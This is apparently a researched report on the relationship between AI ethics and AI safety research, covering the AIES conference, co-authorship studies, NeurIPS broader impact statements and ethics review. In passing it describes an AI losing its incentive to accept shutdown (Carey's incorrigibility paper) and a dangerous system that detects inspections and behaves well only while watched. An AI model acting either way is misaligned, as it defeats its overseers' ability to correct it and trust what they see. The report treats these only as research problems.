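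The main recommendation was to amend the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, and to supervise agents continuously while they operate. Such supervision resembles the reassessment that ACM's code already required in 2018, but a law can bind the company as well as the engineer. Both supervision and reassessment help only if someone can still intervene when they reveal a problem.

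## Did the AI, Ethics, and Society conference bring ethics and safety researchers together?

The Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) has brought ethics and safety researchers together only a little. AAAI and ACM founded it for people in any discipline who study how AI affects society, and its first meeting, in 2018, included both near-term ethics concerns and catastrophic risk. AIES has since grown into a large conference that is mostly about near-term ethics. Researchers in AI safety, who try to keep highly capable systems under control and hard to misuse, publish almost all their work elsewhere.

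### Why the two societies founded it

AIES's first call for papers, *AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*, listed worries about bias, data, regulation, lost jobs and value alignment, which means giving AI systems goals that match what people want. The organisers thought only a "multi-disciplinary and multi-stakeholder effort" could deal with these worries, so they invited philosophers, lawyers, economists, psychologists and historians as well as computer scientists. Because journals matter more than conferences in some of these fields, and a journal may refuse work that has already appeared in full, the organisers let authors publish a one-page abstract and keep the paper for a journal.

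The conference opened in New Orleans on 1 February 2018, just before AAAI's main meeting, and sold out with over 300 people registered, according to the retrospective *1st AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society* (2018). People concerned about catastrophic risk had helped set it up. The programme, AIES's *The First AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2018), lists the Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative among six sponsors, and Russell and Selman among the reviewers. The conference began with a public panel on "the advent and consequences of superhuman intelligence". The panellists included Peter Stone, who had chaired AI100's sceptical first panel.

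ACM's conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) also began in 2018, but its subject is narrower. It mostly covers systems that already make decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or bail. The first AIES call for papers also included "Human-level AI" and "Controlling AI" among its 12 topics, so AIES suited safety researchers better.

Submissions to AIES grew slowly at first, from 162 in 2018 to 237 in 2023, according to the chairs' figures in AIES's *Eighth AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, & Society* (2025). They then nearly doubled to 468 in 2024 and reached 748 in 2025, nearly as many as FAccT received. AIES accepted 238 of the 748. It no longer meets alongside AAAI's main conference, and in 2025 it met in Madrid, its first time in continental Europe. AAAI's *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society* (2024) lists Malmö, Sweden, as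 the site for October 2026. Meeting separately suits a conference of this size, but AI researchers who attend AAAI for other reasons can no longer drop in.

### How much of the work is about catastrophic risk?

*AIES 2018*, a page in the dblp bibliography, lists 57 papers in the first proceedings, not counting invited talks and student posters. Judging by their titles, two clearly concern long-term or catastrophic risk, and two more might, one on AI strategy and one on "normal AI accidents". That is between 4% and 7% of the papers, compared with 18% (ten papers) on bias or fairness. Titles are a rough guide, since a paper on value alignment could be about a household robot or a superintelligence. All four papers were among the 32 that the organisers chose for talks, which gave the subject some prominence.

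*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, by Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, was one of the two clear cases. They warned that politicians and companies who talk about a race to develop AI may help start one. Competitors afraid of losing could cut corners on safety, and rival states could move closer to conflict. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted researchers to describe AI in ways that encourage cooperation instead. Their argument suited a mixed audience because a rushed release can harm people whether the product is a biased hiring program or a much more dangerous system.

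The other was Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, about machines that learn what people want by observing them. Such a machine has a reason to obey a shutdown command, because the command is evidence that people dislike what it is doing. Carey showed that the machine can lose this reason if a programmer makes an error in its model of human wishes. The paper was technical work on the problem that IEEE's AGI committee had called corrigibility.

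Later counts show little sign of growth in this kind of work. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 by title and abstract. They defined safety as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. Only 63 (3.7%) of the 1,708 papers at AIES, FAccT and a smaller conference on equity and access met this definition. Even if all 63 had appeared at AIES, they would have made up 8% of its 767 papers. The share about catastrophic risk was probably lower, because the definition includes general research on how models work. Of the safety papers they found, 97% were at conferences on machine learning or language processing.

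Talk sessions at AIES in 2025 had titles such as "Mitigating Bias", "Shifting Power in AI Ecosystems" and "Integrating AI into the Workplace". None mentioned catastrophe or loss of control. AIES's call for papers for 2026, *9th AAAI Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2026), still welcomed safety researchers by including "Control, alignment, and scalable oversight of AI systems". Scalable oversight means ways for people to supervise AI whose work is too difficult or plentiful to check directly. But this was one of 30 topics, and "Human-level AI" was no longer listed. The organisers also especially encouraged work "grounded in real-world AI deployments". This preference is sensible for research on discrimination, but it puts research on systems that don't exist yet at a disadvantage.

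### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The two groups also disagree about what matters. Many ethics researchers share Blue and Hogan's objection that fear of a speculative disaster distracts from harms AI is already doing, and add that it diverts money and talent. The organisers of a Copenhagen workshop were still making this complaint in 2026, when they criticised the millions going to "speculative research" and the sums safety centres spend on lobbying governments (PhilEvents, *1st Critical AI Safety Workshop*).

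Silva and Oduro quote two well-known replies. When asked in 2023 about dangers such as biometric surveillance, Tegmark said that once everyone is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said he believed the possibility of digital intelligence replacing people was "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination".

Tegmark is right about what extinction would mean, but where the next dollar should go also depends on how likely extinction is and how much the dollar would reduce that chance. Someone who thinks the probability is tiny, or that nobody yet knows how to do useful work on it, can reasonably spend the money on a biased medical program that they know how to fix. Someone who puts the probability at 10% will find that choice very hard to defend. Much of the quarrel is therefore about facts, even when people argue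 as if it were about whose suffering counts.

The objection also assumes that more attention for one subject means less for the other. Silva and Oduro criticize the safety movement, but their paper counts give this assumption only limited support. Between 2020 and 2025, the number of safety papers grew from 34 to 1,282, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of the total. The number of ethics papers grew from 318 to 1,213 and stayed at roughly 5% to 7% of the total. Safety did not crowd ethics out of the research literature, though ethics might have grown faster without it. Paper counts are also a poor measure of influence over governments and companies, which many critics care about most. Silva and Oduro point out that most AI companies' frameworks for catastrophic risk contain nothing that would trigger action over racial discrimination.

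Their deeper objection is that slavery and colonialism were catastrophes for Black people, so a field that classifies racism as "bias" has already decided whose catastrophes count. This is a fair warning about how to define catastrophe, but it doesn't follow that every discriminatory AI system is a catastrophic risk. Their more practical point is that safety measures can themselves discriminate. Several papers in their collection found that software for removing toxic language harms speakers of African American English. Those papers present this as an ethics problem, so safety researchers who build such filters may never see the finding.

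Their data also complicate the view that safety researchers are preoccupied with extinction. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about controlling untrustworthy AI, deceptive AI, tests for dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Most were about understanding how models work, attacking them to find weaknesses, or training them to behave as intended. Some of those researchers surely had loss of control in mind, but their methods are also useful for ordinary chatbots.

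### Three attempts at a truce

Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risk, called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists" in a 2018 paper on reconciling them. He thought a more important division was between researchers who build AI out of intellectual curiosity and those who want it to benefit society. Presentists and futurists both want AI to benefit society, so they could work together on changing researchers' norms, making AI more beneficial and improving policy. Baum expected that emphasising near-term AI would often help, because more people are interested in it. This is good advice for a campaign, but presentists and futurists must still decide how to divide a research budget.

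Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in 2019. *Bridging Near- and Long-Term Concerns about AI* called the division a mistake and argued for more attention to the connections. One possible connection is that a government that learns to inspect hiring software will have trained inspectors and legal powers when it needs to examine a more dangerous system. The connection is weaker if that system can detect an inspection and behave well during it, because inspecting hiring software gives inspectors no practice with that problem.

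At AIES in 2020, Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone questioned the labels themselves. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020), they replaced the single distinction with four questions about a piece of research:

- Does it concern today's AI or much more advanced systems?
- Are the effects immediate, or do they unfold over a long time?
- How certain are they?
- How extreme could they be?

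The answers can vary independently. Face recognition already exists, for instance, but a government could use it to make a dictatorship last for generations, which would be a long-term and extreme effect. The usual labels fit such cases badly. In its summary of the paper, *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)* puts race relations and power dynamics under long-term issues, although many people who study them would say they work on present harms.

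This proposal is the most useful of the three to a conference, because organisers could ask authors to answer the four questions instead of choosing a side. That would remove disagreements caused by loose wording, but people who fully understand each other may still disagree about whether a disaster that might happen deserves more effort than an injustice that is certain.

### Who writes papers with whom

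If these proposals had worked, more ethics and safety researchers might be writing papers together. Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured this in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, using 102,329 papers published at 12 venues since 2020. Four of the venues cover machine learning, five cover language processing, and the others are AIES, FAccT and a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning.

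They wrote a list of 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias". They kept papers that matched at least one keyword, then used a language model to remove those mainly about something else, which left 6,442. Each paper's score was the share of its matching keywords that came from the safety list. By this measure, 2,874 papers were purely safety, 2,959 purely ethics, and 609 (9.5%) mixed. They also scored authors based on their papers, and counted any two who had written a paper together as linked.

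Co-authorship shows a divide between the two sides. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of co-authorship links joined people on the same side. The sides had similar numbers of links, so the share would have been about half if people had chosen co-authors without regard to side.

However, Roytburg and Miller go too far when they describe the 83.1% as links between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". A paper counts towards the score of everyone who wrote it, so an author with only safety keywords can't have written a paper with an author who has only ethics keywords. The links that did cross must involve authors with both kinds of keyword, whom the study somehow assigned to a side. Authors with both kinds made up 51% of the people with two or more papers, by the study's own count, so the two camps don't look sealed off from each other.

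Some of their other results are also weaker than they first appear. Roytburg and Miller consider the connection between the two sides fragile because the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between them. But the figure was still 53% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of it reflects how much any network depends on a few prolific people. Chains of at most five steps connected safety authors to ethics authors slightly more often (17% of pairs) than they connected ethics authors to each other (15%).

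How papers are labeled also matters. Silva and Oduro's collection included 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labeled as safety research, but only 27% of these met Silva and Oduro's narrower definition. Many of the rest were about making ordinary models reliable. Part of the gap may therefore be between technical and social research, and have little to do with how people feel about extinction.

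Co-authorship also can't show whether people read, cite or argue with one another. Researchers mostly write with their students, supervisors and colleagues, so a safety researcher could learn a great deal at AIES without finding a co-author there. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that they measured social separation, not a complete lack of influence. They did not compare people who attend AIES with similar people who don't, so they can't rule out that the gap would have been wider without the conference.

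### Do they discuss each other's ideas?

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) came closer to answering this by examining the content of papers. It compared 1,775 papers from AIES and FAccT with 1,780 safety papers, many of them preprints from laboratories. A language model scored how directly each paper discussed the other field and how far it combined the two, using the full text of nearly all of them.

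Three-quarters of the AIES and FAccT papers never referred to safety research, and 60% of the safety papers never referred to ethics research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed 95.4% of all the papers as "disengaged". That word is a little harsh, since a paper on bail decisions need not discuss loss of control. But researchers seriously tried to join the two fields in only about 21 of the AIES and FAccT papers. In about 26, they rejected the safety field's approach, for example by arguing that people who fear loss of control assume AI has abilities it often lacks. That argument has become weaker as AI agents have become more capable.

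These small numbers depend on difficult judgements. The two researchers at first agreed only moderately with the model's scores, and agreement improved after they read its reasons and changed some of their own scores. A different reader might find 15 bridging papers or 40, but the count of 21 would have to be very wrong for such papers to be common.

Ethics and safety research overlapped most often on value alignment. Safety researchers have methods for training a model on people's preferences, and ethics researchers ask whose preferences it should learn and what to do when people disagree. Each group needs the other's work, which may be why collaboration works better here than on robustness to attack. None of the 59 papers bridging the two fields addressed that subject.

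### A newer association

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) has both subjects in its name. It grew out of the UK government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, according to CDAC Network, an affiliated humanitarian organisation. Russell chaired a steering committee from May 2024, and the association became a non-profit that November. Unlike AIES, it set out to influence governments as well as publish research.

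The association held its first conference on 6 and 7 February 2025 in Paris, at the headquarters of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. ICT4Peace, a foundation that took part, noted that the conference came just before a summit of governments in the same city. The Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025) reported that the association ended the meeting with a ten-point call to action for policymakers, researchers and companies.

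A year later, more than 800 researchers from 65 countries came to the second conference at UNESCO's Paris headquarters, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety*. The speakers covered both ethics and safety. Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* describes a panel on human rights and social norms, while *IASEAI‘2026 Conference*, from the German research centre DFKI, describes research on safe AI and a workshop on working across disciplines. AAAI's publishing arm handled the proceedings, which include Roytburg and Miller's study.

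Roytburg and Miller welcomed the association but noticed that its call for papers still tended to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. AIES similarly separated them in 2018, when Carey spoke in a session on value alignment and the session on bias followed an hour later. Joint conferences, which AAAI members also said in 2025 that they wanted, may not give the people who attend a reason to work together. Roytburg and Miller proposed tracks that accept only papers written jointly by technical and social scientists, with reviewers from both sides. Such a rule would almost by definition create the missing links, though some authors would probably meet it by adding a colleague's name to a finished paper.

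## Why did NeurIPS require broader impact statements, and what did authors write?

NeurIPS wanted researchers to consider the possible harms of their work as well as its benefits. In 2020 it required all of the roughly 9,400 papers submitted to include a broader impact statement, a passage on the work's possible effects on society. The rule therefore reached researchers who might never attend a conference on the subject, such as AIES. Authors typically wrote a paragraph, and the social concerns they raised most often were bias and privacy. Neither of the two main studies of the statements measured how often authors mentioned catastrophic risk. NeurIPS dropped the separate statement after one year.

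### The proposal to use peer review

The rule closely followed a proposal from the Future of Computing Academy, then a new group within ACM. Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues published it in March 2018 as a blog post, *It's Time to Do Something*. They complained that computing researchers wrote only about the benefits of their work, as if doctors described what a treatment cures and ignored its side effects. They wanted peer reviewers to insist that papers and grant proposals "rigorously consider all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative". Authors would have to support their claims with earlier research or reputable journalism. Reviewers could start with the next paper they reviewed, without waiting for a conference to change its rules, and cite the blog post as justification.

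As a starting point, Hecht and colleagues suggested that authors should be expected to address any relevant harm that had received significant media coverage. By that test, a paper on more capable general-purpose AI might have had to discuss loss of control, which newspapers had been covering since at least 2009. But the proposal's own examples concerned issues such as low pay for online piecework, the energy used by blockchains, privacy and lost jobs.

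The proposal penalized researchers more for failing to disclose harms than for doing harmful work. Reviewers would reject a health paper that ignored privacy, but Hecht and colleagues thought conferences should still publish a paper that everyone agreed would do more harm than good. They preferred to make it harder for someone who repeatedly chose harmful projects to get a job or a promotion. Publishing such papers is sensible when the research might put people out of work, because the public benefits from the warning, but it is a poor rule for a paper that explains how to make a dangerous virus, since describing the danger honestly does nothing to reduce it.

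They expected researchers to object that nobody can predict how people will use a technology. They answered that researchers already make such predictions whenever they claim a benefit, and that some harms are easy to foresee. For example, it had been obvious for years that self-driving cars could put drivers out of work. They also predicted that some authors would paste in stock wording, and thought even that would be better than saying nothing, as was usual.

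### What the 2020 rule required

NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020) required a statement of each work's potential broader impact, "including its ethical aspects and future societal consequences". Authors had to cover good and bad outcomes, and the statement did not count towards the eight-page limit. The organisers explained that machine learning increasingly affected society, so researchers should also consider "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure". Deborah Raji, then at New York University's AI Now Institute, thought the rule might also be a response to questionable papers at recent conferences. In VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020), she gave the example of a program that writes online comments and could spread misinformation.

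The organisers gave conflicting accounts of how reviewers would use the statements. In February 2020 Michael Littman, the communications chair, told VentureBeat that the statements would appear only in the final versions of papers, and that most reviewers would judge technical merit alone. The organisers later told authors that reviewers would check whether the statement was adequate, but that the chairs would not reject a paper solely because of it. The call for papers separately allowed rejection on ethical grounds, for instance if the main purpose of the work was to injure people.

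Authors could reasonably conclude that they would face no penalty for a poor statement. About 9% of submissions had no statement, although authors had to add one if NeurIPS accepted the paper. Authors whose work was very theoretical could write that the question did not apply.

### How the statements were supposed to help

*Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) gave the fullest account of how a short impact statement at the end of a paper might do good. Five of its six authors worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They included Jan Leike, a safety researcher, and Allan Dafoe, who worked on AI governance. Several had helped write an unofficial guide to the statements, which the NeurIPS website linked to.

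They thought the benefits could come in four ways:

- **Anticipation:** researchers know the technical limits of a method and may see its likely uses before anyone else does.
- **Action:** if researchers describe a danger early, others can look for a fix, and governments can prepare before a product arrives.
- **Reflection:** writing the statement may lead researchers to choose different projects in future.
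- **Coordination:** many statements read together could show which risks the field agrees about.

Early warning matters most for catastrophic risk, but Prunkl and colleagues based their argument on societal effects in general and did not ask authors to discuss catastrophes.

They were far from confident that the rule would work, partly because of an earlier trial in which a British research funder asked nanoscientists to list the possible environmental, health and social effects of projects they wanted funded. Very few applicants addressed environmental effects, and none addressed future effects on society. Most wrote about fairly minor matters such as laboratory safety, and some later said they had felt "out of their depth". The applicants who did better had brought in specialists from other fields.

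Prunkl and colleagues expected similar trouble at NeurIPS. The organisers had given little guidance and had not explained exactly what the statements were for. Computer scientists are not trained to forecast social change, which is hard even for social scientists. Authors also had little incentive to try, because reviewers judged the paper, and working on the statement took time away from it. Those who worked for companies also had reason to play down harms, since an admission could embarrass their employer or lead to a lawsuit.

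The proposed remedies included example statements, prizes for good ones and help from outside experts. Prunkl and colleagues warned that very detailed guidance could produce stock answers. Under any of these remedies, authors would still have written the statement after doing the research.

### What authors wrote in 2020

For *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021), Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos read statements from NeurIPS's 1,899 accepted papers in random order, stopping after 300 because new ones were adding little. They listed themes as they read, then counted how often selected themes came up.

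The most common topic was efficiency, which appeared in 30% of the statements. Authors often treated it as good in itself and didn't say how it would affect anyone. Bias and fairness came up in 24%, robustness and reliability in 21%, privacy in 19%, the environment in 10%, and work and the media in about 6% each. These figures cover both benefits and harms, so the 19% for privacy includes work that was meant to protect it.

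Some authors mentioned harm only in passing. One group described the benefits of a method for training AI by trial and error, then added that people could apply any such method to military activities and that theirs was "no exception". Another argued that its method was unlikely to help anyone misuse the technology because it only improved on existing methods. Others claimed that their work had no negative effects. Nanayakkara and colleagues did not count how many statements took each approach.

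Some of the statements suggested ways to reduce harm. About 21% gave advice on using AI safely or effectively, such as checking that a model's assumptions hold before relying on it. Only 6% gave advice on fairness and 5% on privacy. In 24% of the statements, authors indicated who should act, sometimes naming themselves but often the companies and practitioners who would use the work.

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) covered all the accepted papers except one that NeurIPS had since taken down, and relied mainly on automatic counts. The average statement was 169 words long, and half had 138 words or fewer. The shortest were just "Not applicable". After reading every statement of up to 60 words, the researchers classed 185 statements (10% of the total) as opting out. Depending on how one counts the doubtful cases, the share is between 7% and 11%. A quarter of theory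 papers opted out, compared with 1% of papers on the social aspects of machine learning.

Ashurst and colleagues compared how much the statements discussed benefits and harms by counting synonyms of "positive" and "negative". The average statement had 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative", and 80% of statements had at least one synonym of "negative". The researchers acknowledged that this is a very rough measure. An author who expects a method to help doctors diagnose cancer may not use any word for "positive", and "negative" may refer to a test result. Still, the imbalance fits what Nanayakkara and colleagues found by reading statements.

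The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a language model that preceded ChatGPT. Some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on its analysis of misuse, fairness and energy use. OpenAI might have published such an analysis without the rule, but NeurIPS had at least given it space to do so.

Hecht and colleagues had predicted that even stock wording would be an improvement, and some evidence supports this. Nanayakkara and colleagues cite an earlier study that found open discussion of social benefits or harms "extremely rare" in influential machine learning papers. In 2020, most authors wrote something. That is progress if the aim was to get harm mentioned, but it doesn't show that anyone changed their research. The call for papers came out only a few months before the deadline, when many projects were already well advanced.

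### Did anyone mention catastrophe?

Some authors may have discussed catastrophic risk or loss of control, but nobody seems to have counted them. Nanayakkara and colleagues reported no theme for either. The rarest impact they reported, wider access to technology, appeared in 17 of the 300 statements. Catastrophic risk was probably less common than that, since otherwise it would likely have had its own theme. About 10% of the statements mentioned when effects might occur, but in no more detail than "immediate" or "long-term".

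Ashurst and colleagues counted 202 uses of the word "safety" in the full set of statements. The count is weak evidence of concern about catastrophic AI risk, because an author could be writing about the safety of a self-driving car. The researchers have published the statements as a dataset, so anyone could search it for words such as "extinction" and read the results.

Authors could have left out such warnings without being careless. NeurIPS publishes many papers on subjects like removing noise from photographs, where a paragraph on human extinction would be out of place. The GPT-3 paper is a more interesting case because its authors included Amodei, who had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Yet Ashurst and colleagues mention only misuse, fairness and energy use when they describe its impact statement. The authors may have thought GPT-3 too weak to threaten human control. If so,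 the statement did what NeurIPS asked, but a series of papers could each make AI slightly more capable without giving any of their authors a reason to discuss where the series was heading.

### What authors thought of the rule

*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) surveyed 50 people, 74% of whom had submitted a paper to NeurIPS that year. The vast majority had spent less than two hours on the statement. More than three-quarters of those who submitted thought reviewers had ignored their statement, and almost 90% found it unclear how reviewers would judge it. When asked what would have helped most, 92% wanted examples.

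Respondents were more evenly divided on the idea itself, with 44% agreeing that "broader impact" was the right way to frame the requirement and 56% disagreeing. One wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels". Another complained of "one more burden" on overworked researchers. Supporters valued having to think about the effects of their work. Respondents volunteered through social media, email lists and chat groups, so the percentages may not be typical of NeurIPS authors. But their reports of haste and confusion are consistent with the short statements most authors wrote.

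Roger Grosse, of the Vector Institute in Toronto, publicly predicted that the rule would "lead to trivialization of important issues". He suggested that NeurIPS's corporate sponsors publish statements about their own impact. That was a good idea, because a company's decision to release a product usually matters more than one researcher's decision to publish a method. But a company would have had the same reason as its employees to leave out anything embarrassing.

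Joe Redmon, who had helped create the popular object-detection system YOLO, disagreed that social impact should be left to specialists. He had given up computer vision because of its possible dangers, and he told critics that almost nobody would publish facial recognition research if they took its broader effects seriously. Raji told VentureBeat that leaving the subject to specialists was "a misunderstanding of your responsibility as a researcher". She thought people were alarmed because their education had not given them a vocabulary for discussing social impact. But requiring a statement doesn't provide that education, which was one of Prunkl and colleagues' objections.

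The rule also drew attention on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss catastrophic risk. Commenting on Ofer's *The recent NeurIPS call for papers*, Wei Dai wondered whether "wokeness" was a step towards a more enlightened morality or would collapse after doing a lot of damage. One comment can't represent a community, but it shows that someone interested in AI safety could see the rule as part of other people's political project.

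Others saw a common interest. Ashurst, Campbell and colleagues (2020) ran a workshop, *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research*, at NeurIPS that December. Russell helped organise it, as did Raji and Solon Barocas, both known for their work on discrimination by algorithms.

### Why NeurIPS dropped the separate statement

The 2021 program chairs concluded from the workshop and the survey of authors that researchers wanted more guidance and more flexibility. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) explained in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that authors could now discuss negative effects anywhere in the paper, and that a checklist question would remind them to do so. They could answer "no" without being rejected for it. The discussion now counted towards the page limit, which the chairs raised from eight pages to nine.

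Beygelzimer and colleagues hoped that authors would consider harm earlier if the discussion of it was no longer an appendix to the paper. They suggested topics such as disinformation, surveillance, fairness, privacy, security and the environmental cost of training large models, but did not list loss of control. Authors could also fill the extra page with another experiment, so it did not guarantee more space for discussing harm.

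Most authors wrote nothing about impact in 2021, when they were free not to. In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) searched the papers accepted that year for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion in 768 of them, or 33%. They may have missed a few discussions that used other words, but they read a dozen of the remaining papers and found none. In 2020, 90% of authors had made at least some attempt to discuss impact.

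Liu and colleagues then read 231 of the discussions. In 14%, authors warned about malicious users, and in 11% they proposed a way to reduce a harm. Authors had put such a measure into practice in only five papers (2%). Although NeurIPS had asked about negative effects, 36% of the discussions included positive effects, and some of those included only positive effects.

Some statements mentioned catastrophic risk, at least in passing. Liu and colleagues mention authors who worried that their work could help someone develop biochemical weapons. Another paper was about AI whose behaviour doesn't match human values, and its authors suggested training such systems on people's preferences before releasing them. Liu and colleagues give these as examples and did not count the others. They noticed that authors repeated a short list of possible misuses without distinguishing much between them, so a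 weapon might appear on the same list as fake news.

Authors also tended to assign responsibility to others. Some left it to the people who would apply their work, and others to future research. A third group argued that their paper added no new risks to those of its research area. Liu and colleagues quote authors who did not expect to cause any harm "beyond what is already known". This may be true of a single paper, but if every author in a field can truthfully write it, nobody has to account for the field's combined effect. That is a serious gap for catastrophic risk, which is more likely to come from years of accumulated progress than from one paper.

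### X-risk sheets

In 2022 the safety researchers Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika proposed an "X-risk sheet" in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. On this form, authors explain how their work might reduce existential risk and whether it improves safety more than it improves AI's general abilities. They also have to describe a way the work could increase the risk.

The question about general abilities is the most useful, because research meant to make AI safer can also make it more powerful. For instance, a better way to train a model to follow instructions reduces unintended behaviour but also makes the model easier to sell, and the profits can pay for a larger model. People writing ordinary impact statements could easily list the first effect as a benefit without ever thinking of the second.

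The sheet suits people who already work on safety. Someone who had found a cheaper way to train large models might have the most important answers but little reason to fill it in. If a conference made the sheet compulsory for everyone, most authors would probably write "not applicable", as many theorists did in 2020. No major conference seems to have tried this. Requiring it only for papers that make general-purpose models more capable would avoid much of the wasted effort, but organisers would have to decide which papers that covered.

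### ICML's ready-made sentence

ICML later brought back the separate statement. By February 2024, it required every paper to end with a statement, outside the page limit, on the work's ethical aspects and its consequences for society. Authors who had little to add could use wording ICML supplied, which said that their work aimed to advance machine learning and had many potential consequences for society, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here".

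ICML warned authors to think before using its stock statement, because anyone could see it if a reviewer later raised an ethical concern. But ICML had still officially approved the kind of wording that Hecht and colleagues wanted to discourage. In 2020, NeurIPS had similarly let authors state that their work had no foreseeable consequences for society, and some copied the sentence exactly. ICML's version is safer for authors because nobody can prove it wrong. There seems to be no published count of how many use it.

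In *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement* (2024), Jessica Hullman, who had worked on the study of 300 statements, mocked the sentence as authors saying that their work was terribly important for society but that they had run out of space. She proposed that authors discuss harms when they review earlier research, and cite experts who had already studied the subject. Researchers know how to find and summarise papers, and they already expect reviewers to complain about a missing reference.

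This would improve statements on subjects with a good literature, such as bias in hiring, but would help less with a new danger, for which there is nothing to cite. A reader of Hullman's post also objected that authors would copy the same few references from one another, however bad they were. Hullman doubted that the statements had much value in their current form, and said she was only trying to make an existing requirement less painful.

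The best idea for testing whether the statements work came from the same discussion. NeurIPS would excuse a random half of its authors from writing one and compare the two groups a year later. Researchers could then check whether the authors who wrote statements chose different projects or added more safeguards. Catastrophes are too rare for such an experiment to measure any effect on them, so researchers would have to look for changes in behaviour that make a catastrophe less likely.

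### Impact statements in 2026

The NeurIPS approach has spread to research on language processing. ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for conferences in that field, has a checklist on ethics, societal impact and reproducibility, based largely on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist. Researchers in the field also write about the limitations of their work much more often than they used to. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) reports that 0.5% of full-length papers from a leading conference in 2019 had a limitations section, compared with 52% of a sample of papers from 2026. However, these sections are usually about where a method fails, and an author can write a good one without considering the consequences of the method working.

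The NeurIPS checklist question now covers both positive and negative effects on society. *Jet-Long* (2026), a paper on helping language models handle longer texts, answered "yes" and referred readers to an appendix on the possible benefits and harms of using the method. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026) answered "no". The paper briefly mentioned that its statistical method could discourage researchers from reanalysing data until they get the result they want, but, according to its checklist answer, it "did not address any negative societal impacts".

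## How does ethics review of papers work, and what does it miss?

In ethics review, people with expertise in ethics read a research paper after a technical reviewer has flagged it. NeurIPS started it in 2020, the year it introduced broader impact statements, so that authors would not be the only people judging the harm their work might do. It works best when authors have already done something wrong, such as collecting personal data without consent. It is much worse at catching harm that builds up over many papers, as a gradual loss of control over AI would.

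### From checklist to decision

Authors first complete a paper checklist, and NeurIPS rejects any paper submitted without one. It instructs reviewers to reward authors who are open about possible harm. In *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) tested an AI assistant that checked 234 papers, volunteered by their authors, against the checklist. Such a tool might detect that a promised discussion of harm is missing, but judging whether a discussion is any good is harder.

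The technical reviewers read the paper next. On the 2026 form, a reviewer with a serious concern can ask for an expert's opinion on any of eight subjects, including privacy, discrimination, and "safety and security". A reviewer who is sure that something is wrong is supposed to skip the ethics review and tell the area chair. NeurIPS gives two examples of clear cases, a paper on making autonomous weapons more lethal and one that doesn't discuss the dual-use implications of its method. So an ethics reviewer may never see the most obviously dangerous papers.

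Ethics reviewers then describe the risks and recommend changes. In 2026 each reviewed up to five papers, mostly between 6 and 20 July. Other reviewers were available for late requests until 13 August. Authors see the reports without the reviewers' names and can reply. Technical reviewers and area chairs consider the reports, but only the program chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds alone.

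NeurIPS (2026) describes ethics review as "not a disciplinary or punitive process". When the program chairs have rejected papers for gross violations, they have given the authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit. Inviting resubmission makes sense when paperwork is missing, but less sense when the paper's method would be dangerous however carefully it was described.

### When rejection on ethical grounds became possible

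NeurIPS could reject papers on ethical grounds from the start, in 2020. That year's call for papers included this power, although Liu and colleagues date it to 2021. Littman, the communications chair, told VentureBeat that a flagged paper would need a positive assessment from both the ethics and the technical reviewers.

The chairs also used their power to reject papers on ethical grounds, according to their own account, quoted in the Computational Complexity blog post *The Ethics Board* (2021). They had appointed an ethics adviser and 22 ethics reviewers, who assessed 13 papers that technical reviewers had both flagged and rated highly. The chairs rejected four "because of ethical considerations" and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes. Some authors had to rewrite their impact statements, and others had to remove problematic datasets.

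The confusion probably comes from NeurIPS (2020) separately promising not to reject a paper solely because of its impact statement. A paper could still be rejected because the work itself was harmful, even if the statement was good.

### How many papers reviewers flag

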